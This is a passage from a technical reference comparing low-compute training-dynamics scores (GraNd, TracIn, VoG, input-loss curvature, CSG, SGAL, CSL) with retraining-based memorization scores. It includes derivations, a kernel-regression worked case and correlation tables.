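Batch normalization blurs this separation. Many image networks use it to rescale each unit's values by their average and spread over the batch. Changing one input therefore also changes the losses on the others, and the input gradient of the batch loss includes those effects. Parameter gradients have a similar problem. A derivation in *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) implies that the effect of a training step on a hard example's output depends on the other inputs in its batch, even when the model already classifies all those inputs well.

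### What one training step does to an example's own loss

Let g be the parameter gradient on an example z. A step of gradient descent on z alone, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. To first order, the change in the loss is the gradient times the movement:

L(z, θ − ηg) ≈ L(z, θ) − η g·g = L(z, θ) − η‖g‖².

The step therefore lowers the example's own loss by about the learning rate times the squared norm of the example's gradient. In the earlier data of nine zeros and a 10, with loss ½(θ − x)², the gradient on the 10 is −9 at θ = 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the predicted drop is 0.1 × 81 = 8.1. The step moves θ to 1.9, and the loss falls from 40.5 to 32.8, a drop of 7.7. The error comes from the curvature of the loss and shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

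The approximation can also be accurate in a small network. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 240,000 parameters on MNIST and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual effects of individual updates on the loss for 100 test images.

But the calculation leaves out the other examples. The loss on an ordinary picture of a cat falls largely because the model trains on other pictures of cats. In a batch of b examples, the drop in the loss on z is about

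(η/b)(‖g‖² + Σ_j g_j·g),

where the sum runs over the rest of the batch, and later batches without z change its loss too. Garima and colleagues show that if every step used a single example, the loss reductions on z over all the steps would add up exactly to its starting loss minus its final loss. Self-influence counts only the steps on z itself.

The first-order formula also ignores the effect of later steps. Suppose the nine steps after the step on the 10 use the nine zeros. Each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so only 39% of the original shift of 0.9, or about 0.35, remains at the end. The formula still assigns the whole shift to the 10. Summing these scores over training therefore measures how hard an example pushed the model, which can differ from the leave-one-out effect because the rest of training may undo or reinforce the push.

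### GraNd

Paul and colleagues defined GraNd, short for gradient norm, as

GraNd = average over runs of ‖∇L(z, θ_t)‖,

where θ_t is the set of parameters at a chosen epoch t. To compute it, they trained ten networks from different random starting points, took the parameter gradient on each example in each network, and averaged the lengths.

The justification for GraNd is based on how much an example can affect the loss on other examples. Removing z from a training step changes the rate at which the loss on any example q falls, and the size of that change is at most η‖∇L(q)‖ × ‖∇L(z)‖. The factor η‖∇L(q)‖ doesn't depend on z, so an example with a small gradient can't have much effect on any prediction in that step. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because it may be at right angles to the gradient on q. GraNd therefore gives only an upper bound on an example's influence on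 others within one step, and it can't identify which predictions the example affects.

GraNd requires the same short training runs as EL2N, plus a parameter gradient for every example in every run. Paul and colleagues found that gradient norms from the early weights of a single run didn't work for choosing data, but averaging them over several runs did. They derived EL2N by assuming that the gradients of the different logits are roughly orthogonal and of similar size for all examples, which leaves only the error norm ‖**p** − **y**‖. Choosing data by EL2N also worked better than choosing it by GraNd, so the extra gradients didn't help for that purpose.

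According to the original 2021 paper, GraNd also worked at initialization, before any training, and networks trained on the highest-scoring examples did significantly better than networks trained on a random subset of the same size. This was surprising because a random network has learned nothing about the data. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with an updated version of the original code and with a separate implementation that trains in 12 epochs. GraNd at initialization did not beat random selection in either case, and it did worse in the second.

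GraNd at initialization ranks images in much the same order as their input norm, the overall size of their pixel values. Kirsch explains this with a one-layer classifier, whose gradient norm is exactly the error norm ‖**p** − **y**‖ times the input norm ‖x‖. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error norm is about 0.95 for every image and only the input norm varies.

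The original result came from a bug in the Flax software library. When told to load the checkpoint at step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest checkpoint instead, so the scores for "untrained" networks came from trained ones. Flax's developers fixed the bug in April 2021, but Paul and colleagues didn't know about it and didn't rerun their experiments. They have since corrected the paper. GraNd scores computed after some training did reproduce, and they agreed closely with EL2N and forgetting counts.

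### Self-influence by TracIn

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up the first-order effects of training steps. Its main use is to estimate cross-influence, but setting the second example equal to the first gives a self-influence score:

TracIn self-influence = Σ_i η_i ‖∇L(z, θ_i)‖²,

where θ_i is the ith checkpoint and η_i the learning rate at the time. One trains the model once, saves some checkpoints, computes the parameter gradient on each example at each checkpoint, and adds up the squared lengths weighted by learning rate. On CIFAR-10, weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results in a test on mislabelled images.

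The formula assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, which moves the model in a different direction, so the drop in loss is no longer η‖g‖². Garima and colleagues still expect the checkpoint formula to be useful, but its justification is weaker with Adam.

The TracIn paper used only the last layer's gradients for CIFAR-10 to save compute. In a fully connected layer, one example's gradient is δaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The norm of δaᵀ is ‖δ‖ × ‖a‖, which can be computed without forming the full matrix. In the last layer, δ is **p** − **y**, the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. TracIn self-influence then becomes the squared norm of this error times the squared norm of the layer's input features, summed over checkpoints. This is close to a running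 total of squared EL2N from one run, and it leaves out the gradients of earlier layers.

Checkpoint choice is the main weakness. Once the model fits an example, that example's gradient is tiny, so late checkpoints add little to the score. Garima and colleagues warn that using the final model alone can give noisy results, and they recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than scores from the last checkpoint did.

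### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, used a different input gradient, that of the label's logit rather than of the loss. Let S_t,i be the gradient of the logit with respect to pixel i at checkpoint t. Then

VoG = (1/N) Σ_i (variance of S_t,i over the checkpoints),

where N is the number of pixels. They average the gradient over the color channels first, and afterwards rescale the scores within each class by subtracting the class mean and dividing by the class standard deviation. The idea is that the model keeps revising which pixels matter in a difficult image. VoG also works with the model's predicted label in place of the given one, so it can rank unlabelled images.

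Text has no pixels to vary smoothly, so *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) takes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model.

VoG requires a separate forward and backward pass at each checkpoint because training doesn't compute the logit's gradient. Agarwal and colleagues found that the last three checkpoints were enough for a stable ranking. Computing VoG at three checkpoints would add less than 1% to the training compute of their 350-epoch CIFAR runs.

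The relationship between VoG and error rate reverses during training. When Agarwal and colleagues computed VoG from the first three epochs, the model made the fewest errors on test images with high scores. When they computed it from the last three, the model made the most errors on high-scoring images. They attribute the reversal to easy examples dominating the early updates and difficult ones dominating the late updates. Anyone using VoG therefore has to know which stage of training the checkpoints come from.

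VoG can also miss an example that is difficult throughout training, because a gradient that never changes has zero variance, however large it is. In the one-weight classifier, the logit is wx and its gradient with respect to x is w for every input, so all examples would get the same score. VoG can distinguish examples only if the gradient depends on the input, as it does in a deep network. As evidence that VoG detects memorization, Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels and found that the shuffled examples had a different average VoG from the rest (p < 0.001). This is weak evidence that VoG ranks memorized examples above others, because with tens of thousands of images even a small difference in averages would be significant at that level.

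### Input-loss curvature

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how sharply the loss curves around each example. They use a Hessian, as influence functions do, but with respect to the input rather than the parameters. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and the score sums their squares so that upward and downward curvature don't cancel.

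Garg and colleagues avoid computing the Hessian. They add a small random perturbation hv to the input, where every entry of v is +1 or −1, and check how much the input gradient changes:

curvature = (1/nT) Σ_t Σ_k ‖∇ₓL(x + hv_k, θ_t) − ∇ₓL(x, θ_t)‖²,

with n random directions and T epochs. For small h this is proportional to the sum of squared eigenvalues, on average over the random directions. Each epoch requires n + 1 input gradients per example, so ten directions would mean eleven gradient computations on top of the one for training. In their paper on CSL, Ravikumar and colleagues put the total at about 14 times the compute for CSL. Measuring curvature less often reduces this, and Garg and colleagues did so every fourth epoch on ImageNet.

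Curvature at the end of training is a poor score for memorization. An earlier method, which used one direction and only the final model, had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with memorization scores on CIFAR-100, against 0.82 for the new one. The two methods differ in both direction and averaging, but the way curvature changes during training also supports averaging. On CIFAR-100, average curvature rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell. In the one-weight classifier, the second derivative of the loss with respect to x is p(1 − p)w², which is 0.25w² when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01w² when p is 0.99. Confident predictions therefore flatten the loss even around examples that the model has memorized.

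The same formula gives 0.01w² when p is 0.01, so curvature is also low when the model is confidently wrong. With w fixed at 1, summing the squared curvatures for the four made-up examples from the previous section gives 0.23 for the unstable one, 0.14 for the rare one, and 0.07 for both the easy and the mislabelled one. Yet when Garg and colleagues changed 1% of MNIST's labels, the relabelled images had some of the highest curvatures in the set. Most of the useful signal must therefore come from something the one-weight model lacks, probably the way a deep network bends its decision boundary around an isolated example.

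Two choices in the method complicate its use as a low-compute substitute. Garg and colleagues chose the perturbation size h by comparing the results with existing memorization scores, which a new dataset won't have, though they report that the results aren't sensitive to such choices. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, also affects which examples rank highest. Without it, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, such as "girl" and "baby". Curvature computed without weight decay also agreed less with the memorization scores, which had missed these pairs.

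Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, extended curvature scores to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. They trained models on between 128 and 10,240 images and counted how often the models reproduced training images. Average curvature over the training images rose along with copying, and it began to diverge from the average over held-out images at about the point where copying began to rise sharply. Average curvature can therefore detect memorization in the model as a whole. The curvature of a single image did not predict how often the model copied it, although copied images had higher curvature than uncopied ones when memorization began.

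Sule and colleagues also proved a bound on the effect of removing an image, but it uses the curvature of the model trained without that image, so computing it requires the retraining these scores are meant to avoid. They tested the idea by removing the ten most memorized images together. The curvature of the retrained model around those images roughly followed the difference in loss over training, until the models became heavily overfitted.

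### Cumulative sample gradient and SGAL

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, presented in 2026 a score that needs neither perturbations nor extra passes. The cumulative sample gradient is

CSG = Σ_t ‖∇ₓL(x, θ_t)‖².

To compute CSG, the code extends each backward pass one layer further, to the input, and adds the squared length of each example's input gradient to that example's running total. In the one-weight classifier with w = 1, each term is (1 − p)². The totals for the made-up examples are 0.17 (easy), 1.91 (rare), 4.00 (mislabelled) and 1.66 (unstable), which rank the examples in the same order as CSL. An epoch at p = 0.0001 adds 9.2 to CSL but only 1 to CSG, so CSG is less sensitive to a single terrible prediction. CSG also counts epochs more heavily when the network's weights are large.

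Ravikumar and colleagues found that input gradients rise, peak and decline during training, and that the weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights, does the same at about the same time. The chain rule explains part of the connection. If W is the first layer's weights, the input gradient is Wᵀδ and the gradient with respect to W is δxᵀ, so

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖∇_W L‖ / ‖x‖.

Larger weights therefore allow larger input gradients. The two peaks coincide empirically, but the inequality doesn't imply that they must. Fitting the data increases the weights early in training, and weight decay shrinks them once most losses are small.

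*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* proposes ending training when the weight norm peaks. The paper reports that this peak coincides with the first low point of the validation loss, which is also where input gradients agree best with memorization scores. The rule needs no validation set, and stopping at the peak takes only 10–30% of the usual epochs.

SGAL (Sample Gradient Assisted Loss) uses the same stopping point t* but adds up losses:

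SGAL = Σ_{t ≤ t*} L(z, θ_t).

SGAL is CSL cut off at t*, and it requires no per-example gradients if the weight norm determines t*. It agrees with memorization scores slightly better than CSG does, but it is much worse at finding label errors when there are many. With 30% of CIFAR-100's labels wrong, its AUROC was 0.847, compared with 0.994 for CSG.

The table's figures are relative to one full training run with CSL logged, which is set to 1. The figures for TracIn, curvature, CSG and SGAL come from *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, and those for GraNd and VoG follow from the numbers of epochs and checkpoints above.

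| Score | Gradients for each example | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| GraNd | One parameter gradient in each of ten 20-epoch runs | About 1 |
| TracIn self-influence | One parameter gradient per checkpoint | 26 |
| VoG | One input gradient per checkpoint | About 1.01 with three checkpoints |
| Input-loss curvature | n + 1 input gradients per epoch | 14 |
| CSG | One input gradient per epoch, from training itself | 0.1–0.3 |
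| SGAL | None | 0.1–0.3 |

TracIn's figure of 26 depends heavily on the setup. Using nine checkpoints from a 270-epoch run would add only about 3% to the arithmetic of training, so the higher figure presumably comes from using many more checkpoints or from the inefficiency of processing examples one at a time.

Ravikumar and colleagues describe CSG as about 140 times faster than curvature and 10 times faster than CSL. These are best cases, for runs that stop after 10% of the epochs. For runs that stop at 30%, the ratios are about 47 and 3. CSG also saves time over CSL only if the run's sole purpose is to score the data. Someone training a model anyway gets CSL with no extra computation. They would also rarely want to keep the early-stopped model, since stopping ResNet-18 at the peak on CIFAR-100 lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 63.1%.

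The rule also depends on the weight norm having a clear peak at a useful time. One can recognize a peak only after passing it, so some extra training is unavoidable. Without weight decay, the norm may keep growing. The rule can also fail in grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked the weight norm in 14 such runs. In all of them it fell steadily between memorization and generalization, so stopping at the peak would have ended training before the networks generalized. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a different stopping signal that also needs no validation data, based on how well each example's gradient aligns with the weights.

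## Why examples learned late tend to be memorized

Training-dynamics scores come only from training runs that include the example, so in principle they could be unrelated to its memorization score. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about learning speed and the C-score. The usual explanation is that the two are linked because both depend on how much the other training examples help the model predict the example correctly.

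A training step on a batch lowers the loss on an example z by about (η/b)(‖g‖² + Σ_j g_j·g), where g is the parameter gradient on z and the g_j are those on the rest of the batch. Suppose g has length 1 and the batch contains ten examples that resemble z, each with g_j·g = 0.5. The bracket is then 1 + 5 = 6, so five sixths of the drop comes from other examples. Similar examples also lower the loss on z in batches that don't include it, so the model learns z early. If nothing in the training set resembles z, the bracket is 1, and the loss on z falls only in the one step per epoch that includes it. If the batch instead contains ten examples with g_j·g = −0.5, the bracket is 1 − 5 = −4 and the loss on z rises. This happens to a cat labelled "chair" among correctly labelled cats. The model can fit it only after fitting the others well enough for their gradients to shrink.

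Removing z from training takes away only z's own contribution to lowering its loss. If z is well supported by similar examples, they still lower its loss, so a model trained without z gets it right anyway and z's memorization score is low. If z is isolated or contradicts similar examples, only training on z itself was lowering its loss, so its score is high.

More training data doesn't necessarily help a model predict a contradictory example. Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy on the lowest-ranked held-out images stayed low even when models trained on 90% of the data, and was sometimes below chance. They compare this to children who start saying "goed" once they have learned the regular past tense. When they grouped CIFAR-10 images by C-score and plotted accuracy over training, models learned the high-scoring groups faster with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam.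 The gap was wider with SGD, which barely learned the lowest group while the learning rate was large, so how late a model learns an example depends partly on the optimizer.

Two examples support each other when their gradients point in similar directions, which pixel similarity predicts poorly. Jiang and colleagues used each image's closeness to others in pixel space to predict its C-score, and got rank correlations of at most about 0.15. Distances in the network's last hidden layer worked better, especially when neighbours with a different label lowered an example's predicted score.

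### The theorems on learning time and CSL

Ravikumar and colleagues tried to prove a version of this link for CSL, the loss summed over training. They define the learning time T_z of an example as the first T at which the running average of its squared input gradient,

(1/T) Σ_{t<T} ‖∇ₓL(z, θ_t)‖²,

is no higher than a threshold τ. The theorems need four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
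| Smooth loss | The parameter gradient changes by at most ρ times the distance that the parameters move |
| SGD convergence conditions | Each batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, with limited variance |
| Bounded loss | The loss is always between 0 and some maximum M |
| β-stability | Removing any one training example changes the loss on any example by at most β |

The main results are three inequalities between averages over a group of examples:

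average memorization ≤ κ × average learning time + β/M

κ × average learning time ≤ (average CSL − ξ)/M

average memorization ≤ (average CSL − ξ + β)/M.

Here κ is a constant that depends on τ, the learning rate and the noise in the gradients, and ξ is an offset. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the third. Cross-entropy has no maximum, but Ravikumar and colleagues show that the results also hold for it with M replaced by 1.

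The proof starts from a standard result about SGD. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small, each step lowers the expected loss by at least an amount proportional to the squared parameter gradient, minus an allowance for noise. Over the whole run, the squared gradients therefore can't add up to more than the total drop in loss allows, plus the noise. The chain rule limits the input gradient to a multiple of the parameter gradient, which gives

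average squared input gradient over T steps ≤ (a/T) × (starting loss − final loss) + noise,

for some a that depends on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1/√T, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. For the CIFAR runs in the paper, which had about 78,200 updates, that rate would be 0.0036. The actual runs started at 0.1 and used momentum, which the proof doesn't cover.

Next, Ravikumar and colleagues set τ equal to the right-hand side at T = T_z. Solving for T_z makes learning time proportional to the drop in loss. They split this drop by adding and subtracting the loss on z of a model trained without it:

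starting loss − loss with z = (loss without z − loss with z) + (starting loss − loss without z).

The first bracket measures memorization in terms of loss. It equals M times the memorization score if the loss is 0 for a right answer and M for a wrong one. With cross-entropy, it is at least the memorization score, because −ln p changes faster than p. For example, if training on z raises p from 0.20 to 0.95, the loss falls by 1.56 while p rises by 0.75. Stability implies that the second bracket is at least −β, as long as training hasn't raised the expected loss. Therefore κ times the learning time is at least the memorization score minus β/M, which is the first inequality.

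The argument for the second inequality uses the facts that learning z can't take longer than the whole run and that the drop in loss over the run is the sum of the drops at each step. That sum equals CSL minus ξ, where ξ is the same sum as CSL but started one step later.

### What the theorems establish

The first inequality depends on setting τ equal to an upper bound. A bound on the gradients implies that the model learns z by a certain time, but the inequality requires that learning z take at least a certain time, which the SGD result doesn't imply.

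The bound also relies on stability more than it seems to. If removing z can't change its loss by more than β, then its memorization score can't exceed β/M, whatever its learning time. Adding κ times the learning time only makes the bound looser. β must also be large enough to hold for the most memorized example in the set. If one mislabelled image has a memorization score close to 1, β must be close to M, so the bound is close to 1 for every group and therefore uninformative.

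Ravikumar and colleagues show that they can drop the stability assumption if training lowers the average loss on held-out examples. This condition is reasonable for ordinary examples. With ten classes, an untrained network has a loss of about ln 10 = 2.3 on every example, and training usually lowers it even on images the network hasn't seen. But a model trained without a mislabelled image may give that image's wrong label a probability of 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.6. The condition therefore fails for groups made up mostly of contradictory examples, which are among the most memorized.

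The offset ξ causes a different problem in the inequalities for CSL. Since ξ is CSL shifted by one step, subtracting it cancels every loss except the initial and final ones. Suppose the loss on one example is 2.3 for five steps and then zero, and the loss on another is 2.3 for 100 steps and then zero. Their CSLs are 11.5 and 230, and their offsets are 9.2 and 227.7. CSL − ξ is 2.3 for both, so the bound is the same even though the second example was learned much later.

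To compare groups, Ravikumar and colleagues replace each group's ξ with the smallest ξ of any group. The bound then rises with CSL, but only because it becomes looser for groups with high CSL. In the example above, it would be based on 2.3 for the early learner and 220.8 for the late one. A memorization score can't exceed 1, so the larger figure doesn't restrict it.

Applying the theorems to groups requires another assumption, that the SGD result holds for each group's loss. The result is about the loss that training minimizes, which is the average over the whole training set. The loss on a subset can rise while that average falls, as it does for the cat labelled "chair" when the gradients from the rest of the batch oppose its own. The paper also assumes that κ is the same for every group. The bounds don't measure how similar the examples are, although similarity is central to the intuitive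 explanation.

Even if all three inequalities held exactly as stated, they wouldn't determine which of two groups is more memorized. Suppose the upper bound on average memorization is 0.2 for the examples learned by epoch 10 and 0.9 for those learned by epoch 100. The true averages could be 0.15 and 0.05. A low bound guarantees low average memorization, but a high bound allows either low or high memorization. The inequalities also can't rank individual examples, because a group average of 0.5 could come from examples that all score 0.5 or from a mixture of zeros and ones.

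The plots supporting the theorems have a similar limitation. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, sorted the images into bins by one quantity, and plotted the average of another in each bin. Learning time, CSL and Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores all rose together, in nearly straight lines. But averaging over large bins removes most of the disagreement between scores on individual examples. If two scores with bell-shaped distributions have a correlation of 0.3 across 50,000 examples, and the examples are sorted by one score into 50 bins of 1,000, the bin averages have a correlation above 0.99. Ravikumar and colleagues show the spread within each bin in an appendix, but treat it as not directly relevant because the theory is about averages.

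Ravikumar and colleagues also infer from the straight lines that the bounds are probably tight, but bin averages can lie on a straight line far below the bound. Testing tightness would therefore require values for κ, β and ξ.

Ravikumar and colleagues show that memorization and learning time set an upper bound on the cumulative sample gradient (CSG), the running total of squared input gradients. A group with a high average CSG must therefore have substantial memorization, so high CSG is the informative result when looking for memorized examples. CSL instead sets an upper bound on memorization, so a group with a low average CSL must have little. Average CSG can't be strictly proportional to average memorization, because an example that models always get right without training on it has a memorization score of 0 but a nonzero input gradient at the start of training. Like the CSL bound, the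 CSG bound applies to averages, so it doesn't settle the order of individual examples.

### A case with an exact solution

Kernel regression is simple enough that one can calculate both an example's total error over training and the effect of removing it. The worked case below is this reference's illustration, not a published result.

Kernel regression predicts a number for each input by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Let K be the table of similarities between training examples, where each example has a similarity of 1 to itself. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) reviews results showing that very wide neural networks behave like kernel regression when trained in small steps. The similarity between two inputs is then the dot product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, so K has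 much the same role as the products g_j·g above.

Suppose the model starts with a prediction of zero for everything and trains on squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let y be the list of labels and r the list of residuals, meaning labels minus current predictions. The residuals change at the rate

dr/dt = −Kr.

They start at y and end at zero, provided K has an inverse. Adding up the changes over all of training gives −y = −K × (the sum of r over time), so

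summed residual of example i = [K⁻¹y]_i.

The summed residual is like CSL, but it sums the error on example i instead of the loss. It is also the final weight on example i in the model's predictions, so it measures how much that example contributed to the model over all of training.

Bachmann and colleagues give an exact formula for the error on an example after retraining without it, using only the model trained on everything. If the training penalizes large weights with strength λ, the leave-one-out residual is

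(y_i − f_i)/(1 − A_ii), with A = K(K + λI)⁻¹,

where f_i is the full model's prediction for example i and I is the identity matrix. The numerator equals λ[(K + λI)⁻¹y]_i and the denominator equals λ[(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii, so λ cancels. Letting it go to zero gives

leave-one-out residual of example i = [K⁻¹y]_i / [K⁻¹]_ii.

With no penalty, the full model predicts every training label exactly. The leave-one-out residual for example i is therefore the prediction from the model trained with i minus the prediction from the model trained without it. This difference is the counterpart of the memorization score.

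Take an example with label 1 and a single neighbour, with similarity s between them and label y′ on the neighbour. The formulas reduce to

summed residual = (1 − sy′)/(1 − s²)

leave-one-out residual = 1 − sy′.

The table gives the results for s = 0.9. The last row has three neighbours, with similarity 0.9 between every pair of examples.

| Neighbours of an example with label 1 | Prediction without it | Summed residual | Leave-one-out residual |
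|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One, with label 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| One, with label 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.89 | 0.55 |
| One, with label −1 | −0.9 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Three, with labels 1, 1 and −1 | 0.32 | 5.14 | 0.68 |

Summed residual and leave-one-out residual agree in the clearest cases. Both are lowest for the example whose one neighbour has the same label and highest for the example whose one neighbour has the opposite label. But the example beside a neighbour with label 0.5 has nearly three times the summed residual of the isolated example and only about half its leave-one-out residual, so the two measures rank this pair in opposite orders. The same reversal occurs in the last row, where all labels are 1 or −1 and most of the neighbours share the example's label, so it doesn't require an intermediate label.

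Consider an example with one neighbour, whose similarity to it is 0.9 and whose label is y′. The example's summed residual is larger than an isolated example's whenever y′ is below 0.9, but its leave-one-out residual is larger only when y′ is below zero. The two measures therefore rank the two examples in opposite orders when y′ is between 0 and 0.9.

Unlike losses, residuals can change sign during training, so they can cancel when summed. Summing squared residuals avoids this, but the order still flips. The sum is 0.5 for the isolated example and 0.65 for the example beside the 0.5.

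### Isolation and conflict with neighbours

The factor that separates the two measures is 1/[K⁻¹]_ii. It is the part of an example's similarity to itself that no combination of the other examples can reproduce, so it measures isolation. It is 1 for an example with no neighbours, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 with one neighbour at similarity 0.9, and close to 0 for a near-duplicate. In these terms,

summed residual = leave-one-out residual / isolation.

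The leave-one-out residual is an example's label minus what the other examples predict for it. For an isolated example, they predict 0, so its whole label counts as memorized. If an example with label 1 has a neighbour with label 0.5, the other examples predict 0.45, and only the remaining 0.55 depends on having the example in the training set.

During training, though, the model has to give two nearly identical inputs different outputs, and it can do so only through the small respect in which they differ. The residual of the example beside the 0.5 is

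0.75e^(−1.9t) + 0.25e^(−0.1t).

The fast term comes from what the two examples share, and the slow term from the difference between them. At t = 1 the residual is 0.34, slightly below the isolated example's 0.37. At t = 5 the residual is still 0.15, while the isolated example's is below 0.01. Most of the summed residual comes from this long tail. Summing over all of training therefore gives more weight to conflict between close neighbours, and less to isolation, than removal does.

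Stopping the sum before about t = 2.3 corrects the order by ranking the isolated example higher. The ranking by learning time also depends on the threshold. If an example counts as learned when its residual falls to 0.1, the isolated example is learned at t = 2.3 and the other at t = 9.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 changes these times to 0.69 and 0.55, and the order then matches the effect of removal.

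The exact formulas apply only when the similarities stay fixed during training. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* gives a kernel formula for removing data that is similarly restricted to models that stay close to a linear approximation throughout training. Ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn, and may separate two similar images much faster than a fixed kernel would.

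Still, such conflicts occur in real data. Among the 32 CIFAR-100 images with the highest CSL, Ravikumar and colleagues found duplicates with conflicting labels, including a pair labelled "crab" and "spider". If a network can't tell the two copies apart, it can't give both labels a probability above 0.5. The average loss on the pair then never falls below ln 2, or 0.69, so their average CSL over 200 epochs is at least 139. An isolated image whose loss stays at 4.6 for 20 epochs and then drops to almost nothing has a CSL of only about 92.

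The memorization scores would probably have the opposite order. A network trained without the "crab" copy nearly always predicts "spider". When trained on both copies, it predicts "crab" perhaps half the time, so the "crab" copy has a memorization score of about 0.5, while the isolated image can have a score close to 1. This may be why the memorization scores did not identify the conflicting pairs that ranked highest by curvature.

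## How closely the cheap scores match rankings from retraining

Disagreements like the one over the "crab" and "spider" pair matter little if they are rare. To find out how common they are, researchers have computed training-dynamics scores for whole datasets and compared them with C-scores or memorization scores from thousands of retrained models.

### Learning speed and EL2N

Jiang and colleagues report the closest match. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and, after each epoch, compared the running average of each score with the C-score. The average probability of the given label reached a Spearman correlation of about 0.9 at its best epoch, and forgetting counts peaked slightly lower. C-scores computed with an Inception network correlated above 0.91 with those from three other image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-11 and VGG-16. The average probability therefore agreed with the C-score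 nearly as well as C-scores from different architectures agreed with each other.

The 0.9 is a maximum over epochs, and finding the best epoch required the C-scores. Someone scoring a new dataset without C-scores wouldn't know when to stop averaging and might do somewhat worse.

The C-score is also easier to approximate than the memorization score, because it averages over training subsets from 10% to 90% of the data. Small subsets separate the easy examples from the very easy ones. With large subsets, models get most CIFAR-10 images right almost every time, so their order is partly due to chance. Suppose models predict two held-out images correctly 99% and 99.5% of the time. If each rate is estimated from 1,200 models, the standard error on the first is about 0.3 percentage points, so the two images could easily swap places. Jiang and colleagues found that the single subset size whose ranking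 best matched the full C-score was 30% of the data for CIFAR-10, 10% for MNIST and 40–50% for CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores use 70%, so a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with the C-score doesn't imply one of 0.9 with the memorization score.

EL2N, the error norm averaged over several short runs, has a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the memorization score, according to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). That paper credits the result to *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which compared ten scores for deciding which training data to discard. Sorscher and colleagues expected the memorization score to be good for this purpose, but wanted alternatives that took less compute.

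Horoi and colleagues use EL2N to study fine-tuned models, and they take the 0.78 correlation as a sign that classifying difficult examples correctly often requires memorization. But Feldman and Zhang's scores come from networks trained from scratch. A pretrained model may already have learned most of what makes an example hard for a new network, so the correlation could be quite different after fine-tuning.

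### Eight scores against the same memorization scores

Ravikumar and colleagues compared CSL, the loss summed over training, with four other scores. They used Feldman and Zhang's published memorization scores and the same architectures, a small Inception network for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Their 2026 paper added TracIn self-influence, the cumulative sample gradient (CSG) and its loss-based variant SGAL.

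Loss sensitivity, one of the original five scores, comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). It measures how much the average loss later in training would change if one training image changed slightly. As originally defined, it requires backpropagation through all the training steps in between, so it takes a lot of compute. It is the only one of the eight scores that measures an example's effect on the loss across the data, not just on its own loss.

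The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with the memorization score, followed by the cosine similarity in brackets. The "top" columns cover only the images with the highest memorization scores.

| Score | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, top 5,000 | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, top 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | 0.79 (0.87) | 0.40 (0.93) | 0.64 (0.79) | 0.21 (0.94) |
| SGAL | 0.77 (0.86) | – | 0.62 (0.78) | – |
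| Loss sensitivity | 0.76 (0.81) | 0.39 (0.97) | 0.17 (0.49) | 0.04 (0.79) |
| CSG | 0.72 (0.84) | – | 0.52 (0.71) | – |
| TracIn self-influence | 0.71 (0.83) | – | Too expensive to run | – |
| Forgetting frequency | 0.59 (0.76) | 0.29 (0.96) | 0.04 (0.49) | 0.15 (0.68) |
| Input-loss curvature | 0.49 (0.69) | 0.16 (0.87) | 0.33 (0.62) | 0.05 (0.84) |
| Final loss | 0.17 (0.24) | 0.06 (0.33) | 0.50 (0.64) | 0.12 (0.78) |

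CSL has the highest Pearson correlation in every column, though its lead over loss sensitivity on CIFAR-100 is small. TracIn had a lower correlation than CSL despite using 26 times as much compute, so the parameter gradients added nothing useful to the losses, at least here. SGAL stops after 10–30% of the epochs and loses only 0.02 in correlation, which suggests that the later epochs contribute little.

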